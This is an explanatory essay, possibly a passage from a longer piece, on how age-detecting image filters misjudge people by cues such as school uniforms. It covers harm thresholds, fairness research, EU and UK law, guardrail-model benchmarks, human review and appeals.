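*Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* tested this kind of training on models that judge whether a person in a photograph is blond. Editing the photographs to change the person's apparent sex changed 10.3 per cent of verdicts with ordinary training and 2.5 per cent with the penalty. Accuracy fell from 95.5 to 94.1 per cent with the penalty.

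But the gap between men and women with the same hair colour grew from 47 to 51 percentage points. The paper attributes this to hair length, which correlates with sex in the photographs but is unchanged by the edits, so a model can stop using the jaw and still rely on the hair. A filter trained on swapped uniforms could likewise rely more on classrooms. Adding the edited pictures as extra training examples, without a penalty, worked better here, cutting the changed verdicts to 4.7 per cent and the gap to 45 points, although the gap grew slightly on a second set of faces.

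Results from medical imaging are more encouraging. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) trained a model to detect fluid around the lungs, using X-rays in which the disease was artificially linked to the patient's sex. Adding one synthetic X-ray for each real one, with the link reversed, made the model more accurate on unbiased data.

Some methods also require someone to label the misleading cue in the training pictures. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) describes one, Group DRO, which minimises the error for whichever group does worst. Training a filter for minors on pictures with swapped clothing appears to be only a proposal so far.

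Weakening a cue can also lower recall where the cue is informative. Suppose 60 per cent of minors and 5 per cent of adults have a young-looking face, whatever they wear. As in the earlier example, a fifth of the people pictured are minors, and 40 per cent of minors wear a uniform in both countries. Among adults, 1 per cent wear one in A and 20 per cent in B. A model trained in A blocks everyone it rates as more than 50 per cent likely to be a minor, which means anyone with a young-looking face or a uniform. The table compares this model with one that ignores clothes.

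| Per 1,000 people | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Minors caught, of 200, using face and uniform | 152 | 152 |
| Adults blocked, of 800, using face and uniform | 48 | 192 |
| Minors caught, using face only | 120 | 120 |
| Adults blocked, using face only | 40 | 40 |

Ignoring clothes spares 152 adults in B but only eight in A. In both countries, the filter then misses another 32 minors.

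### The threshold that minimises harm

Whether that trade is worth making depends on F, the harm of blocking an adult, and M, the harm of missing a minor. If p is the chance that the person is a minor, the expected harm is (1 − p)F from blocking the picture and pM from passing it. These are equal when p is F / (F + M), the threshold given earlier. That threshold is 10 per cent if missing a minor is nine times as bad as wrongly blocking an adult, and 25 per cent if it is three times as bad. The formula does not depend on country or group, so if the estimates of p are correct everywhere, one threshold minimises total harm everywhere.

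The estimates are wrong in B, and a service might raise the threshold there to protect students. In the next table, each blocked adult counts as one unit of harm.

| Rule used in country B | Minors missed | Adults blocked | Harm if a miss counts 3 | Harm if a miss counts 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model from A, threshold of 10 or 25% | 48 | 192 | 336 | 624 |
| Model from A, threshold of 90% | 152 | 8 | 464 | 1,376 |
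| Face only, threshold of 10 or 25% | 80 | 40 | 280 | 760 |

Raising the threshold makes matters worse because the model ranks people in the wrong order. It gives a person in uniform with an adult-looking face an 81 per cent chance of being a minor, and a young-looking person without a uniform only 65 per cent. The correct figures for B are 17 and 69 per cent. Any threshold high enough to avoid flagging the first person also fails to flag the second. The service would have to correct the weight the model gives a uniform, using local data on who wears one.

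Which of the other two rules is better depends on how much worse it is to miss a minor than to block an adult, and no formula can determine that. Using the uniform this way blocks 32 more minors and 152 more adults, so it is better only if missing a minor is at least 4.75 times as bad as blocking an adult.

### Different thresholds for different groups

A service could also set thresholds by ethnicity or sex. In NIST's test, one age estimator with a threshold of 25 passed 17 per cent of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa. A higher threshold for East African women would stop some of those girls, but it would also make adult women from the region prove their age for several more years than other women. Two women with the same estimate would be treated differently because of where they or their parents were born. Defenders of the higher threshold can answer that a common threshold already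 protects East African girls less than others. Moving the threshold cannot equalise every error rate at once when groups contain different shares of minors.

European law makes the ethnic version hard to defend. The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000, which covers services offered to the public, forbids treating a person less favourably because of ethnic origin. For services, it has no general exception for good intentions. A neutral practice that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination, unless it has a legitimate aim and the means are "appropriate and necessary".

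Protecting children is a legitimate aim, so the dispute would be over necessity. A service would struggle to show that a misleading cue was necessary if a better one would protect children equally well. EU law on religion and age is narrower, since the equivalent directive covers employment but not services. Britain's Equality Act 2010 covers religious discrimination in services as well as employment, but its ban on age discrimination in services does not protect under-18s.

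The service would also have to find out which group each person belongs to. Article 5(1)(g) of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, bans systems that categorise individuals by their biometric data, such as facial images, to infer their race, political opinions, union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban would probably cover a filter that guessed ethnicity from a face to choose a threshold. The article exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, which should make it easier for auditors to compare error rates between groups.

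Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), systems that infer sensitive characteristics protected by EU data protection law count as high-risk, which brings extra duties. Age and sex are not among those characteristics. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, notes that estimating age from a face for an age check is outside the high-risk category. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems* reports that the high-risk duties for biometric systems will start on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026.

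In the draft guidelines, the Commission also considers that a system following a person with a red scarf or a blue jacket does not use biometric data. By the same reasoning, a filter that inferred religion from a headscarf alone might fall outside the ban, while one that inferred it from a face would not. Most image filters process the face and the scarf together, so it is unclear how a regulator would treat them.

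### Written rules and local context

If a filter takes its rules as text, a service can change the standard for a region without retraining the filter. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) applied five written policies to the same 62 pairs of images. The share counted as unsafe ranged from zero under the most permissive policy to 59 per cent under the strictest, which forbids even a couple's embrace.

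Models often fail to follow such changes. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pictures that one policy permits and another forbids. A model earned credit for a pair only if it judged the picture correctly under both policies, so random guessing would score about 25%. The researchers also trained their own small model on such pairs.

| | Score on pairs | Accuracy on policies held out from training | Seconds per picture |
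|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 1.6 | 50.7% | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.8 | 53.5% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5 | 68.9% | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.6 | 78.3% | 6.0 |
| PolicyShiftGuard, 7 billion parameters | 72.1 | 69.9% | 0.2 |

People reached 90 per cent accuracy on the held-out policies. The small model did best on the pairs, but Gemini was more accurate overall on the held-out policies. One untrained model, Qwen3.5, rose from 18.6 to 29.8 on the pairs when it wrote out its reasoning, but it took 13 seconds per picture. When Song and colleagues trained their own model to reason first, it did worse than the version that gave only a verdict. Stronger models have appeared since, but speed will still limit their use on every upload.

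A model that reasons about rules can also over-block. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 7 per cent of the harmless Taiwanese prompts, the highest rate of any model Chu and colleagues compared, although it used the same written policy as Llama Guard.

Explaining a local meaning helps some models and harms others. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested models on 300 posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted groups use in a friendly way. People from those groups labeled the posts. Adding definitions of friendly and hostile use brought Gemma 2 and GPT-4o closer to the community's labels but moved Llama 3 and WildChat further away. ShieldGemma, which received only a sentence saying that reclaimed language was allowed, improved the most. Its scores fell by an average of 0.13 for friendly posts, but they also fell by 0.06 for hostile ones, so more real abuse could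 pass. All the systems did worst on the slur reclaimed by Black communities.

After receiving the definitions, the models repeated the new words in their explanations, whatever the verdict. An explanation that quotes the rule is therefore weak evidence that the model applied it. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026) also notes that free-form reasoning is hard to check against the policy meant to justify the verdict.

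Regional knowledge can also introduce stereotypes. A model told that a garment is a political symbol in some region might treat everyone there who wears it as suspicious. In the tests by Jang and colleagues, a model acting as a regional expert gave higher scores to scenes with a harmful local meaning. But every scene was harmful, so the tests did not measure how often the model would judge a harmless scene harmful. With GPT-5.4, the role raised scores by 0.40 points on East Asian scenes and by 0.20 on ordinary harmful requests, which suggests that part of the effect was general strictness.

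Companies already use such models. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a safety model trained to reason about content policies. In the generator's thinking mode, this model and the check on the request together caught 406 of 464 forbidden images. OpenAI reports no false positive rate and no results by region or group, so outsiders cannot tell whether reasoning has reduced mistakes about dress.

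### People who know the culture

*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that moderation also needs deliberation, appeals and interpretation of a community's values. In country B, a reviewer who recognised a university's pin and belt buckle could tell many students from schoolchildren. Of every 1,000 people, 184 look adult but wear a uniform (152 adults and 32 minors). If each picture shows one person, a service that receives a million pictures a day would need about 180 to 260 extra moderators to review this group, each handling 700 to 1,000 items a day, the pace moderators described to Elswah and colleagues.

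Written background can help reviewers judge comments from another culture. In *LLM-C3MOD*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2025) asked three non-Koreans to judge 12 translated Korean comments. The reviewers were right 22 per cent of the time without notes and 61 per cent with notes that GPT-4o had compiled from web searches. They saw the same comments twice, so some of the gain may come from the second look. GPT-4o's own accuracy rose from 67 to 92 per cent with the notes.

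Park and colleagues then had three copies of GPT-4o judge 171 comments and sent only those on which the copies disagreed to human reviewers. The reviewers judged 28 comments and got 21 right. The copies were unanimous on the other 143 but wrong on 31 of them, so most of the system's mistakes never reached a person. Sending only uncertain cases to reviewers will not help the students if a filter classifies people in uniform as minors with high confidence.

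Appeals can correct mistakes that a classifier makes with high confidence, but only when somebody complains. A student whose picture is removed has a reason to complain, while a child whom the classifier mistook for an adult may never learn of the error.

A service can also ask for better evidence of age. This works for a user's own account, but not for a stranger in an uploaded photograph. Most adults would lose a few minutes and some privacy, but some have no identification to show. The World Bank estimated in 2022 that about 850 million people had no official identification. If 5 per cent of the 192 blocked adults in country B were among them, about ten would be unable to regain access this way. A selfie check could replace identification, but it would again rely on estimators that make more errors for people born in some regions. A school, an employer or a community organisation could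 vouch for them, but the service would have to trust local institutions it may know little about.

### Appeals and published error rates

The EU's Digital Services Act requires some of these safeguards. Under Article 17, a hosting service that restricts a user's content as illegal or against its terms must explain why and disclose any use of automated means. Article 20 requires online platforms to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, which can't be fully automated. People who reported content can also complain if the platform leaves it online. Article 21 adds access to an outside dispute body. Small companies are exempt from most of the complaint duties.

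These rules fit age checks less well. If a service moves an adult to its teen version, it may not be restricting anything the person posted, so it is unclear whether Article 20 applies. Article 28 requires platforms open to minors to protect those minors, but does not require platforms to process extra personal data to find out who is a minor.

Article 15 requires services to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, and Article 42 requires the largest platforms to break these figures down by official EU language. Arabic is not one of those languages, and the law does not require error rates by dialect, ethnicity or dress. A platform could therefore comply fully without revealing that its filter mishandles uniforms. A company's separate duty to assess risks to fundamental rights, including non-discrimination, might lead it to check for such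 errors, but the law does not prescribe a test like the one with changed outfits.

### When over-blocking is the intended price

The best defence of present practice is that missing a child can be far worse than blocking an adult. A missed picture may contribute to lasting abuse, while the adult may only lose the use of an editing tool. If a missed minor counts nine times as much as a blocked adult, the model from country A does less total harm in B than the model that ignores clothes, with 624 units of harm instead of 760. On this view, catching another 32 minors justifies blocking the students' pictures, and a service should not give that up just to improve its error rate.

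This argument justifies a low threshold, but it does not justify leaving the errors unevenly distributed between countries. The same model catches 152 minors in each country, yet it blocks 48 adults in A and 192 in B. The extra adults in B are blocked because nobody corrected what the model had learned about uniforms. Meta's recent settlement does not discourage this pattern, because it limits only how often minors may pass as adults.

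Better local knowledge would not remove the whole difference. Even in B, a uniform is twice as common among minors as among adults, and with a ratio of nine to one, a correct model would still block everybody who wears one. The service could defend those blocks as necessary, but it would owe the students a quick way to correct them, since they bear most of the burden of protecting other people. The defence is weaker when a false alarm leads to an account ban or a police report, because F is then much larger than when someone only loses a picture.

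A bad cue also lets children through. In country C, where few pupils wear uniforms, the model from country A treats ordinary clothes as evidence of adulthood. With a threshold of 10 per cent, it passes people without a uniform whose chance of being a minor is really 10 to about 15 per cent. The service could catch them by lowering the threshold to about 6 per cent everywhere, but that could block more adults in all three countries. Correcting the weight of a missing uniform in C would catch the same children without changing results in the other two countries.
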